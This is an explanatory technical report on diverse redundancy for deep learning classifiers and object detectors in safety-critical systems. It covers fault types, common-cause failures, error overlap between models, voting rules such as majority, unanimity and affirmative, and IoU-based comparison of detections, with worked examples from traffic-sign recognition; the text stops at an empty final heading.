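# Diverse redundancy of deep learning models in safety-critical systems

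## What is diverse redundancy, and which faults is it meant to handle?

Diverse redundancy is an engineering method for systems whose mistakes can injure people. Two or more components perform the same task, and their designers make them different so that a single cause is less likely to make them all fail at once. The method is older than machine learning, but it is now also used with deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers that learn their behaviour from training examples instead of following written rules. Such models now read road signs in cars, and misreading a sign is the kind of mistake the method is meant to handle.

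A sign reader crops the sign from the camera image and passes it to a classifier. The classifier assigns a probability to each kind of sign in its training set, and the system reports the sign with the highest. Engineers usually treat that probability as the model's confidence. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, found that the image classifiers they tested often classified "Speed Limit 20" as "Speed Limit 70". A car that acted on that label could speed up where it ought to slow down. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, warn that an in-car sign reader can also misclassify roadside advertisements, branded stickers and placards as traffic signs. Gao and colleagues note that a high probability does not always mean a correct answer, so high confidence is little protection against these errors.

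Such a mistake may leave no sign inside the model. The arithmetic is correct, the weights (the numbers set by training) are intact, and the program has not crashed. The confidence score comes from the same calculation as the wrong label, so whatever makes the label wrong can also make the score too high.

Simple checks outside the model catch some mistakes. The British vehicle tester Thatcham Research drove three cars fitted with intelligent speed assist, which uses camera and GPS data to show the driver the current limit. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three at times displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, including 5 and 100 mph, and that a Thatcham engineer argued for filtering such readings out. Such a filter would reject a reading of 100 but not a 20 misread as a 70, because both are real limits.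 Comparing successive video frames also helps. The system that Mishra and colleagues built keeps the last five labels for each sign it tracks and chooses one that appears often enough and with enough confidence. This raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over judging each frame alone, since blur and glare can change the label from one frame to the next. But if the classifier reads a 20 as a 70 in all five frames, the system will still report a 70.

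### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers use three words for what goes wrong, and keep them apart. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from engineers at Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations, take their terms from the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie. A fault is the known or supposed cause of a change in the system's state that may later make the system fail. A failure is the point at which the system no longer performs its intended function. The error lies between them: the wrong state itself, such as the label "70" sitting in the car's memory. If some other component blocks that label before it reaches the speed control, there has been an error and no failure. Redundancy does its work on that link. (Machine learning researchers also use "error" for the gap between what a model has learned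 and the true relation it should have learned. Here it means a wrong output.)

Errors in a deep learning system have three main sources. The most familiar is the random hardware fault, a physical event that occurs at an unpredictable time. For example, radiation can flip a bit in memory, and *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) studies networks meant for environments where this happens often. Many flipped bits do no harm, and the share that do depends partly on the network. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) reports simulated faults in the registers of a chip built to run neural networks. A fault was more than ten times as likely to cause a critical error when LeNet, a small network, was trained on a harder set of images (70.8% training accuracy) than when it was trained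 on handwritten digits (98.6%).

A systematic fault is one that people introduce during design, programming or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. A programmer might attach the wrong name to one of the classifier's outputs, or an annotator might label a batch of "20" speed-limit signs as "70". The underlying software can also contain systematic faults. Networks usually run on frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that their developers did not follow safety-related programming practices when writing these very large codebases.

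A model can also be wrong when the hardware works and no one has made a mistake, because what it has learned does not cover the input. This is called a model insufficiency. For example, *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page in a Kia owner's manual, warns that the system may mistake numbers on other signs for the speed limit, and lists signs in shadow and signs attached to another vehicle among the conditions that cause trouble. Delseny and colleagues trace model insufficiencies to three steps in making a model: the chosen type of network may be unable to represent the true relation exactly, the training set is only a sample of what the world contains, and the training procedure may stop at a network that is worse than the best one available.

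The border between a systematic fault and an insufficiency is not sharp. Mislabelled training pictures of worn signs count as a fault, and too few such pictures count as an insufficiency, but the car makes the same mistake either way. For redundancy, the distinction matters less than the fact that both kinds of problem cause the same error whenever the same conditions recur.

### Why an identical copy is not enough

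Suppose the car carries a second computer with an exact copy of the model, and a small program compares the two labels. Each model, together with its inputs and the hardware it runs on, is called a channel. If radiation flips a bit in the first computer and changes its label to 70, the second computer still outputs 20, and the mismatch exposes the fault. But if a programmer swapped the names of the 20 and 70 classes before copying the software, both computers output 70. Both copies also make the same mistake if the model never learned to read a 20 half hidden by a branch, because they use the same weights to perform the same arithmetic on the same image. In both cases the labels match, so the result is an undetected error, a wrong output that the system passes on as if it were right.

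Identical copies do not protect against faults introduced in training. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes storing a network's most critical weights in triplicate and taking the majority value. This is a sensible defence against flipped bits, but if a weight was set badly in training, all three copies hold the same bad value.

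Redundancy means having more than one channel, and diversity is the deliberate difference between channels that is meant to stop them from failing together. Engineers call the failure of several channels from one shared cause a common-cause failure, a problem they faced long before neural networks. The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations* describes how backup systems in the North American blackout of 2003 failed in the same way as the primary systems because they were not different enough.

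Redundant channels can differ in many ways. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) distinguishes channels that use different kinds of input from channels that differ in design, each with its own type of model, training data and development team. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes taking the second input from outside the car. A car that sees a traffic light through its camera could confirm the colour from a radio signal sent by the roadside infrastructure, and a dirty lens or an unusual lamp housing would not affect the second channel. Using two classifiers with one camera is cheaper but much weaker.

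According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), the benefit of diverse redundancy depends on how strongly the channels' failures correlate. Building the channels differently helps only if it lowers that correlation, and two networks that differ in every layer can still both read the half-hidden 20 as a 70.

### Systems that may stop and systems that must go on

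Dual modular redundancy uses two channels. If their outputs differ, the system can detect a fault but cannot tell which channel caused it. Triple modular redundancy adds a third channel, so the system can use the majority output. A component called the voter compares the outputs and decides what to report. In the simplest rule that Gao and colleagues describe, the voter reports a class only if more than half of the models choose it. If three models choose three different classes, the voter reports none of them. If two of the three make the same mistake, it reports the wrong class even when the third model is correct.

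The right response to a loss of output depends on what the system controls. A train can brake to a standstill, and a speed-limit display can go blank. Each of these is a safe state, a condition with acceptable risk that the system enters when its output is unreliable. Two channels may be enough for a system that can readily reach a safe state, because they only need to detect the problem. A car steering itself at motorway speed, however, has to keep steering until it reaches a place to stop. Where output has to continue, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* calls for three or more channels of different design, each of which should detect its own faults and stop sending output before it disturbs the others.

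People add channels to detect errors that would otherwise go undetected and to increase availability, which is the share of time, or of inputs, for which the system delivers a usable output. These goals can conflict even with the same pair of models. If the voter releases a label only when both channels agree, it catches many errors, but the system gives no output whenever either channel breaks down or makes a mistake. If the voter accepts a label from whichever channel is running, the system keeps working when one channel breaks down, but the label is unchecked.

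Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, put numbers on the trade. They did not use voting. They arranged three small classifiers in a row, and at each stage a further network estimated whether the classifier was fit to answer. If none was, the system withheld its output and left the decision to something outside, which might slow the car or switch on a light to see the sign better. They tested this on 12,630 images of German road signs:

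| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three classifiers, free to withhold | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Three classifiers, forced to answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

The system gave nearly four fifths fewer wrong answers, while the share of right answers hardly changed. Most of the gain came from withholding output, but the first classifier alone would have correctly classified 937 of the 3,533 images on which the system did so. These networks are weak, and their percentages should not be taken as those of a real car. Still, the bottom two rows describe the same classifiers under two different instructions, and a designer has to choose between them.

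### From replicated hardware to separately trained networks

The method began with hardware in 1952, when John von Neumann worked out how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Broken components were then the main reason computers failed. Car makers still replicate hardware. The standard ISO 26262 requires diverse redundancy at its highest integrity level, and Caro Roca, Fornt Mas and Abella Ferrer (2023) note that microcontrollers have often met this requirement with two processor cores running in lockstep. Copies of a program share its bugs, so engineers then had separate teams write separate versions. In later experiments, these versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They were also difficult and expensive to produce, and Madahar and Ashmore (2019), in *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, saw machine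 learning as a way to reduce the cost. Researchers had already tried separately trained programs on character recognition in the late 1990s.

The old scheme is harder to apply to neural networks, and the first obstacle is the specification. Two teams writing a braking controller can work from a document that gives the correct output for each condition, but nobody can write such a document for what a 20 speed-limit sign looks like in rain, at dusk or behind a branch. Cheng and colleagues observe that for vision the labelled data commonly serves as the specification. Two teams that train on the same images therefore work from an incomplete specification with the same gaps.

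Errors are also normal for a neural network, which goes into service with a measured error rate, whereas developers fix a conventional program when they find a defect. "A vision-based speed limit sign system will have a substantive error rate," the safety researcher Phil Koopman said in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *BMW Fiasco* (2023), adding that the manufacturer knew this. European rules require speed assist to show the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in a test drive, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Thatcham instead counted errors at the points where the limit changed, and found that the best of its three cars got about one in ten wrong and the worst about one in four. Those figures are for whole systems with navigation data, so not all of the errors come from the camera's classifier. Still, at similar rates, channels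 would disagree routinely, and a system that treated every disagreement as a computer fault would spend much of its time in the safe state.

Conventional redundant computers should produce results that are identical to the last bit, so any mismatch counts as an error. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* explains why this test does not work for tasks such as finding objects in a camera image. Two sound networks may draw slightly different boxes around the same pedestrian, with confidences of 0.91 and 0.94, and both be right. The voter therefore has to check whether the outputs mean the same thing.

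Brando, Serra and colleagues made an early case for using the method in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (2023). Functional safety is the discipline of keeping risk acceptable when electronics and software malfunction, and its standards were developed around components whose behaviour engineers could specify and predict. Deep learning conflicts with those standards because it is stochastic and depends on its training data. Brando and colleagues use examples to argue that redundancy and diversity can help reconcile the two. A later product description from the same institute, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain*, treats both a random hardware fault and a model's misprediction as single faults, which redundant, diverse execution should make less likely to cause a failure. On this view, a network that makes errors can still be part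 of a safe system, as a memory chip can, provided that something else catches those errors.

The analogy explains why engineers who already trust redundant hardware would consider redundant networks. In 2023 the approach was mostly a proposal, and a year later Aldomà and colleagues, including three of the same authors, wrote that no one had yet studied how to build such ensembles for safety-relevant systems. The analogy is weakest on the independence of failures, which the method most depends on. A stray particle that flips a bit in one computer is unlikely to hit the other at the same moment, but a sign that is faded, tilted and half covered by leaves is hard for every network to recognize.

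## How does a second or third model make errors detectable?

Suppose the voter reports a label only if both classifiers give it. If one reads a 20 speed-limit sign correctly and the other reads it as 70, the labels differ, so the system detects the error and withholds its output. It does the same if one reads the sign as 70 and the other as 50. An error therefore goes undetected only when both classifiers give the same wrong label.

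Comparing redundant hardware components can also miss errors that they share. The vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and enters a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift by a similar amount, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system detects nothing. Comparing two processors in lockstep is less likely to miss a fault, because both would have to fail in exactly the same way. Image classifiers are more like the sensors. Each one reduces an image to one label from a short list, so two models can produce the same wrong label through quite different computations.

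Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, point out that most classifiers have no "don't know" output and always name some class. With two classifiers, disagreement can serve as that output. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, aim to turn wrong outputs into omissions, because the rest of the system can detect a missing output and react to it. Their method wraps a single classifier and blocks its output when several measures indicate high uncertainty. They note that blocking can never increase the number of correct outputs, and that some of the blocked outputs would have been correct. The same applies when a system blocks outputs on which two models disagree.

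### How many errors two models catch

Let p be the share of inputs on which each model is wrong, and suppose that the two models are equally accurate. The error overlap, α, is the share of one model's errors on which the other model is also wrong. Every input then belongs to one of three groups:

- Both models are wrong on a share αp of the inputs.
- Exactly one model is wrong on a share 2p(1 − α).
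- Both models are right on the rest, 1 − 2p + αp.

The first model is wrong on a share p of the inputs, and the second is also wrong on a fraction α of those, so only the first model is wrong on p(1 − α) of the inputs. Only the second model is wrong on an equal share, so exactly one of the two is wrong on 2p(1 − α) of the inputs.

The voter detects at least a fraction 1 − α of a model's errors. The actual fraction can be higher because the voter also catches cases where both models are wrong but give different labels.

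*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, by Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, reports p = 0.0629 and α = 0.444 for networks trained on German traffic signs. With these values, one model alone makes about 629 errors on 10,000 signs, all of them undetected. Two models are both wrong on about 279 signs, so at most 279 wrong labels get past the voter. Exactly one model is wrong on about 699 signs, and the voter withholds its output for these. Both models are right on the remaining 9,022.

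Undetected errors have fallen by more than half, and correct outputs have fallen from 9,371 to 9,022. The 699 withheld outputs include about 350 of the first model's errors, which the second model exposed, and about 350 of the first model's correct labels, which the second model's errors blocked. When two models are equally accurate, comparing them always blocks one correct label for each error it exposes, however many errors they share.

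If the errors were independent, the second model would be wrong as often on signs the first model got wrong as on any other sign, so α would equal p. Both models would then be wrong on a share p² of the signs, or about 40 in 10,000. The measured overlap is seven times as large. With independent errors, the voter would also withhold more outputs, about 1,179 instead of 699, because mistakes that now fall on the same sign would fall on different signs.

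Adding a second model reduces the number of undetected errors by a factor of at least 1/α, which is 2.25 here. This factor depends only on α, not on the error rate. If better training halved the errors of both models but left α at 0.444, the comparison would still be guaranteed to catch only 56% of the remaining errors.

The example somewhat understates how often the real networks were wrong together, because they were not equally accurate. AlexNet was wrong on 4.0% of the test signs, LeNet on 7.0% and ResNet50 on 7.9%. To calculate α, Wen and colleagues divided each pair's shared errors by the larger of the two models' error counts, then averaged over the three pairs. Multiplying α by the average error rate therefore underestimates the shared errors. The reported accuracy figures imply that an average pair was wrong together on at least 330 of every 10,000 signs, compared with 279 in the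 example.

### A measured comparison

Doran and Reif tested pairs of small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using a voter to compare each pair's outputs. One pair consisted of two convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) that differed only in whether they stored intermediate values with one bit or two. One network misclassified 42 images and the other 49. They agreed on the right digit for 9,933 images, agreed on a wrong digit for 21, and disagreed on 46.

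These counts imply that both networks were wrong on 24 images, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong digit on 21 of the 24, compared with about three if each had picked at random from the nine wrong digits. For example, both networks misread a badly written 4 as a 9. A designer therefore cannot rely on wrong models to disagree, and it is safer to treat every coincident error (an input on which two or more models are wrong) as undetected.

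The second model can be less accurate than the first and still expose its errors. Doran and Reif also paired the better of these two networks with a simpler, fully connected one, which was wrong on 160 images but took 8 microseconds per image instead of 328. This pair let through 19 wrong digits, compared with 21 for the more accurate pair, but withheld 158 outputs instead of 46. The weaker network exposed 23 of the better network's 42 errors and blocked 135 of its correct answers. A checker misses the errors it shares with the first model, and the system loses good outputs when the checker is wrong on inputs the first model gets right.

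A system can also add the two convolutional networks' scores for each digit and output the digit with the highest total, instead of comparing their labels. When Doran and Reif did this, the pair classified 9,963 images correctly, more than either network alone. But merging the scores always produces an answer, so the other 37 images all produced undetected errors, against 21 when the voter compared labels. Comparing labels is therefore better when avoiding wrong answers matters more than getting the highest accuracy.

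A single network can also withhold outputs, for instance when its two highest scores are close. Doran and Reif tried this and found that withholding more outputs reduced wrong answers only marginally.

### Majority and unanimity with three models

With three models, the calculation needs both the pairwise overlap and the share of inputs on which all three are wrong. Wen and colleagues use a formula from earlier work that sets this share at α²p. The formula assumes that the third model is wrong on a share α of the inputs that the first two both get wrong, the same share as for all inputs that the first model gets wrong.

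Under this assumption, with the same p and α, all three models are wrong on about 124 of 10,000 signs, exactly two are wrong on 466, exactly one is wrong on 583, and none are wrong on 8,827. The result now depends on whether the voter requires two matching labels (a majority) or three (unanimity).

| Arrangement | Correct | Undetected errors, at most | Withheld, at least | Undetected errors if independent, at most |
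|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 9,371 | 629 | 0 | 629 |
| Two models, must agree | 9,022 | 279 | 699 | 40 |
| Three models, majority | 9,410 | 590 | 0 | 114 |
| Three models, unanimous | 8,827 | 124 | 1,049 | 2 |

A majority vote can fail whenever two or more models are wrong, which happens on 3αp(1 − α) + α²p of the inputs, or about 590 in 10,000. That is hardly better than the 629 errors of one model, for three times the computing. With independent errors the same vote would leave about 114. (Wen and colleagues list a reliability of 0.9886 for three healthy models, but their formula gives 0.941 for these values.)

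The vote makes about as many errors as a single model because the measured overlap is near a break-even point. Dividing the formula by p gives 3α − 2α², the number of errors the vote makes for each error of a single model, if wrong models always agree on the wrong label. This ratio reaches 1 at α = 0.5, and above that a majority vote is worse than one model. At α = 0.8 the vote would make about 704 errors, because two models would often misclassify the same sign and outvote a third that may be right.

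If the same three models must instead all agree, at most 124 errors remain undetected, a fifth of the number one model makes, but the voter withholds about 1,049 outputs, more than one in ten. For 583 of those withheld outputs, two models identified the sign correctly and the third disagreed. Compared with a two-model system that requires agreement, adding the third model removes another 155 undetected errors but withholds another 195 correct outputs.

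The assumption behind these numbers probably overstates how well unanimity works. A sign that two networks get wrong is likely to be a hard one, so the third should be wrong on it more often than α suggests. If the third model were wrong on 70% of the signs that any given pair gets wrong, with the pairwise overlap unchanged, unanimity would leave about 196 undetected errors instead of 124. The majority vote would improve, from 590 to about 447, because the same coincident errors would be concentrated on fewer signs. A team with three trained models can count how often all three are wrong on the test set instead of using the formula.

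Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, review two measures of classifiers' combined abilities that do not depend on the voting rule. Coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one model is right, and certainty is the share on which all of them are. In the worked example, adding the third model raises coverage from 97.2% to 98.8% and lowers certainty from 90.2% to 88.3%. A voter that picks one of the models' labels has an accuracy no higher than the coverage, since no model offers the right label on the remaining inputs. If it accepts every unanimous label, its accuracy is at least the certainty. The choice of voting rule therefore matters only for inputs on which some models are right and some are wrong, which with three models are 1,049 signs. Nagao and Machida derive similar limits for object detectors, whose outputs are boxes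 around objects.

### What the system does after a disagreement

Detecting a disagreement improves safety only if the system acts on it, so designers have to decide in advance what replaces the missing output. The options depend on the machine. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes two models that control a robotic arm. If they diverge, the system can fall back to a safe mode or wait for an operator's approval. The same paper suggests sending disputed diagnoses to a person for review. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* proposes a monitor that hands control to a simpler and safer controller. If two speed-sign readers disagree, the car might adopt the lower limit. That works when a 20 is misread as a 70, but suddenly slowing to 20 on a motorway creates a new danger.

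Withholding output when models disagree can be unsafe. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues put three object detectors into a simulated car. When no majority agreed, the voter gave no output, and the car did not update its speed or acceleration. This is harmless on an empty road, but if the detectors disagree about a stopped lorry ahead, holding the previous speed leads to a crash.

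The voter can also postpone the decision and try again with a new image. Reusing the same image doesn't help. When Doran and Reif gave a trained network the same image 10,000 times, it produced the same output every time. A camera approaching a sign gets a slightly better view with each frame, so a sign reader may be able to wait. Once the car has passed the sign, the reader can't try again, and keeping the old speed limit may be wrong.

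The system has to run both models, compare their outputs and reach the safe state before the error can cause harm. How much time it has depends on the hazard. Saxena (2021), in slides on driverless cars, considers cameras that deliver 30 frames per second. If the car can tolerate the loss of three frames, a failed object detector has to recover within about 100 milliseconds. At 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, the car covers three metres in that time.

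Other machines allow far less time. Doran and Reif mention a machine-monitoring system that must enter its safe state within 10 microseconds. Their convolutional networks needed at least 328 microseconds to process one image on a small test board, so comparing the outputs of two of them would reveal an error much too late for such a machine.

Engineers can build part of this limit into the design. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) presents a tool that chooses redundant arrangements and schedules them on processor cores. Its patterns return the result of a check to the protected function so that the reaction starts within one processing period, which would be about 33 milliseconds for a camera at 30 frames per second. Completing the reaction can take much longer. A display can go blank at once, but a fast train needs a long distance to stop. If the system cannot reach a safe state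 in the time that remains, the outcome may be no better than if the voter had missed the error.

How often the models disagree also limits how the system can respond. In the worked example, two models disagree on about one sign in fourteen. Drivers might accept a display that goes blank that often, but they would not accept a car that braked hard each time.

### Why the detected share is not diagnostic coverage

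The detected share closely resembles diagnostic coverage, a measure that functional safety engineers already use. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* reproduces the car standard's definition of coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial control equipment, gives the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives. That definition counts only dangerous hardware failures. If a component has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and 90% coverage, its diagnostics detect 90 of them and miss 10. The arithmetic for two models has the same form, with 1 − α in place of coverage.

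A hardware failure rate, however, measures physical breakdowns over time, while a classifier's error rate measures wrong labels over a set of inputs and changes with those inputs. If fog hides the digits on a sign from both models, p and α can rise together even though every chip works perfectly. A detected share of 56% on a test set of German signs therefore depends on both the signs and the models.

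A pair of computers can have high diagnostic coverage for hardware faults but detect only a small share of the models' errors, because a flipped bit usually affects only one computer, while a partly hidden sign often misleads both models. Diagnostic coverage also depends on how engineers install the models. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki count a checker as covering random hardware faults only if it runs on a different core from the function it checks.

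Safety standards offer no obvious way to account for the share of errors detected, 1 − α. According to *VEDLIoT* (2022), a paper on deep learning in connected devices, standards based on IEC 61508 assume that software has only systematic faults. Entering 1 − α as diagnostic coverage in a hardware calculation would treat the limits of what a model has learned as random hardware failures.

Researchers sometimes use "coverage" for neural networks in the hardware sense, which adds to the confusion. *DeepDyve* (2020) pairs a classifier with a checker network and measures the share of fault-induced misclassifications that the checker detects. This measure excludes errors the classifier makes without a fault. The paper also weights each kind of misclassification by the risk it creates, and the detected share defined in this report should be weighted the same way. It currently treats a speed limit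 of 20 read as 70 the same as a 70 read as 20, although only the first would prompt the driver to speed up.

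## How can outputs be compared when correct answers differ slightly?

Classical redundant computers compare their outputs with very simple circuits. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) describes two-channel designs in which a comparator checks each bit from one copy against the same bit from the other and raises an error flag if any pair differs. One of these designs then holds the previous value until the copies match again. Such designs rely on healthy copies producing identical bits.

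Neural networks can break that assumption even when the copies are identical, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds up to 101. A network adds up long lists of products in each layer, and the order depends on the chip and the software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single graphics processor usually repeats its results exactly, but that two different processor designs may add in different orders.

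*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) ran one small image classifier on one Raspberry Pi and changed only the software that does the arithmetic. The outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, matching on average for about the first 15 of 23 binary digits. The predicted label never changed, so a bit-for-bit comparator would have raised 1,000 false alarms. Channels with chips from different makers face the same problem to varying degrees. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models across several platforms and found deviations from the baseline in 0.2% of the models on AMD hardware and 14.1% on Macs.

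Designers can sometimes restore exact comparison by converting the network to 8-bit whole numbers, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. After this conversion, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra got identical outputs from two larger networks on two different ARM processors for all 500 test images. The method can fail on some x86 processors, the type in most PCs, because they clip large intermediate sums. The conversion also alters the network slightly, and the small classifier labeled 27 of the 1,000 images differently afterward.

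Exact comparison suits only channels that run the same network. Two networks with different weights should not be expected to produce the same numbers, and an exact match between them would be suspicious. In one trial, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a different arithmetic library, but the software silently kept using the standard one, so they were comparing a program with itself.

Most of these numerical differences are harmless. According to *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), they matter only when the top two answers are so close that a small change can reverse their order. A comparison of what the outputs mean can therefore usually ignore them.

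### Deciding whether two boxes show the same object

A voter for sign readers can compare labels. Object detectors are harder to compare because each one returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and two lists may differ in length and order. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) rejects strict equality as a test for such lists, since boxes can shift slightly from one prediction to the next. A voter can instead count two boxes as the same object if they have the same class, they overlap enough and both confidence scores are high enough.

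The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. It is the area that lies inside both boxes divided by the area that lies inside at least one of them:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose two detectors each draw a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall around a pedestrian, and the second box lies 10 pixels to the right of the first. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so their IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. With the common threshold of 0.5, the voter counts them as one pedestrian. If the second box lay 20 pixels to the right, the IoU would be 0.33 and the voter would count two pedestrians.

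For two boxes of equal size, with width w and a sideways shift of d, the formula reduces to (w − d)/(w + d). A threshold of 0.5 therefore tolerates a shift of up to a third of the width. With a shift of 3 pixels, the boxes for the pedestrian above would still have an IoU of 0.86. For a distant pedestrian only 8 pixels wide, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.45 and the match fails. A fixed threshold thus produces more false disagreements about small objects than about large ones.

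The confidence threshold can also make detectors disagree when their scores are nearly equal. If the threshold is 0.5 and two detectors give a pedestrian scores of 0.51 and 0.49, only the first reports the pedestrian. *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) described this difficulty in conventional programs. When correct programs compare slightly different numbers with a fixed limit, they can produce completely different outputs. A voter could accept a weak score as confirmation if the other detector's score is high, but the same problem would then occur at the lower limit set for weak scores.

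### Three rules for merging detections

In *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, Casado-García and Heras describe a procedure for merging the lists of boxes from several detectors. Nagao and Machida later used the same procedure. It first combines the lists into one, then groups boxes that have the same class and an IoU above 0.5. It uses a voting rule to choose which groups to keep, then removes duplicates within each of them so that the output does not show the same pedestrian several times.

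The affirmative rule keeps every group, even if only one detector contributed to it. The consensus rule keeps a group if more than half of the detectors contributed, and the unanimous rule keeps it only if all of them did. For example, three detectors might observe a street with three pedestrians. All three detectors find the woman on the crossing, two find the man in dark clothes at the kerb, and one finds the child half hidden by a van. Two detectors also mistake a person on a poster for a pedestrian, and one does the same with a litter bin.

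| Rule | Pedestrians found | Pedestrians missed | False pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Consensus | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanimous | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the affirmative rule, the car may brake for a litter bin. With either of the others, it may hit the child.

Requiring unanimity is cautious for sign readers but can be dangerous for object detectors. When two sign readers disagree, the voter withholds the label, and the rest of the system can react to its absence. When detectors disagree about the child, the unanimous rule deletes the box, so the braking software receives the same input as if the child were not there. A disagreement about class can have the same effect. If one of two detectors labels a figure "pedestrian" and the other labels it "cyclist", the procedure puts the boxes into separate groups, and the unanimous rule deletes both, although both detectors found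 someone in the road.

Casado-García and Heras measured the trade-off by detecting pores in microscope images of leaves. They ran one detector on nine altered versions of each image and merged the results. The detector alone missed 1,239 pores and reported 2,341 false ones. The affirmative rule reduced the missed pores to 836 but raised the false ones to 3,600. Unanimity missed 5,567 pores and reported 589 false ones. Consensus fell between the two rules, with 1,330 missed and 1,551 false.

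The best rule depends on which mistakes the detectors make. Casado-García and Heras compared rules on photographs of everyday objects using mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors. For each class, it averages precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) over different levels of recall (the share of real objects found), then takes the mean over all classes. Their best single detector scored 69.8%. Merging the three best detectors gave 77.5% with the affirmative rule, about 71% with consensus and about 61% with unanimity. These detectors reported few false objects but missed many real ones, so the affirmative rule, which accepts every detection, helped. Consensus did best at finding tables in documents.

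The name "consensus" can mislead when there are only two detectors. Casado-García and Heras require more than half of the detectors to agree, which here means both, so consensus is the same as unanimity. *Evaluating object detector ensembles for improving the robustness of artifact detection* (2022) notes this for its own pair of detectors. Nagao and Machida require only half or more, so one detector is enough and consensus is the same as the affirmative rule.

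### Coverage and certainty for detected objects

Measuring mAP requires a voting rule, so a poor score may reflect either the detectors or the rule. To describe a set of detectors before anyone chooses a rule, Nagao and Machida adapted two classifier measures, coverage (at least one version is right) and certainty (all versions are right). A "version" is either a different detector or the same detector with a different camera.

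Nagao and Machida count objects rather than whole images, because a street scene contains many objects and one miss would make the entire image an error. Suppose two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog, and neither reports anything false. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Both measures would be zero if the whole image counted as one answer.

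For each image, the total consists of the real objects plus every false object that any version reports. Coverage is 1 minus the share of this total that all versions get wrong, and certainty is 1 minus the share that at least one version gets wrong. Both are averaged over all images.

Nagao and Machida state that, as with classifiers, the reliability of any voting rule must lie between certainty and coverage. The upper limit, coverage, also applies to any voter that only chooses among the versions' answers.

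The lower limit assumes that no rule discards an object that every version found, but the procedure's grouping of boxes can violate this assumption. For example, if a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide, one detector may draw its box 13 pixels too far left and the other 13 pixels too far right. Each box has an IoU of 0.51 with the true box, so both detections count as correct. But the two boxes are offset by 26 pixels and have an IoU of only 0.21 with each other. The voter therefore puts them in separate groups, and the unanimous rule discards a pedestrian that both detectors found.

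Coverage can also rise without any version finding another real object. Suppose an image contains two pedestrians and two detectors both miss the same one, so coverage is 1/2. A third detector misses that pedestrian as well and reports two false ones. All three detectors are now wrong about only one of four objects, so coverage rises to 3/4. This is consistent with the definition, since an ideal voter would reject the two false pedestrians, but all three detectors still miss the same real one.

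### What happened in the simulator

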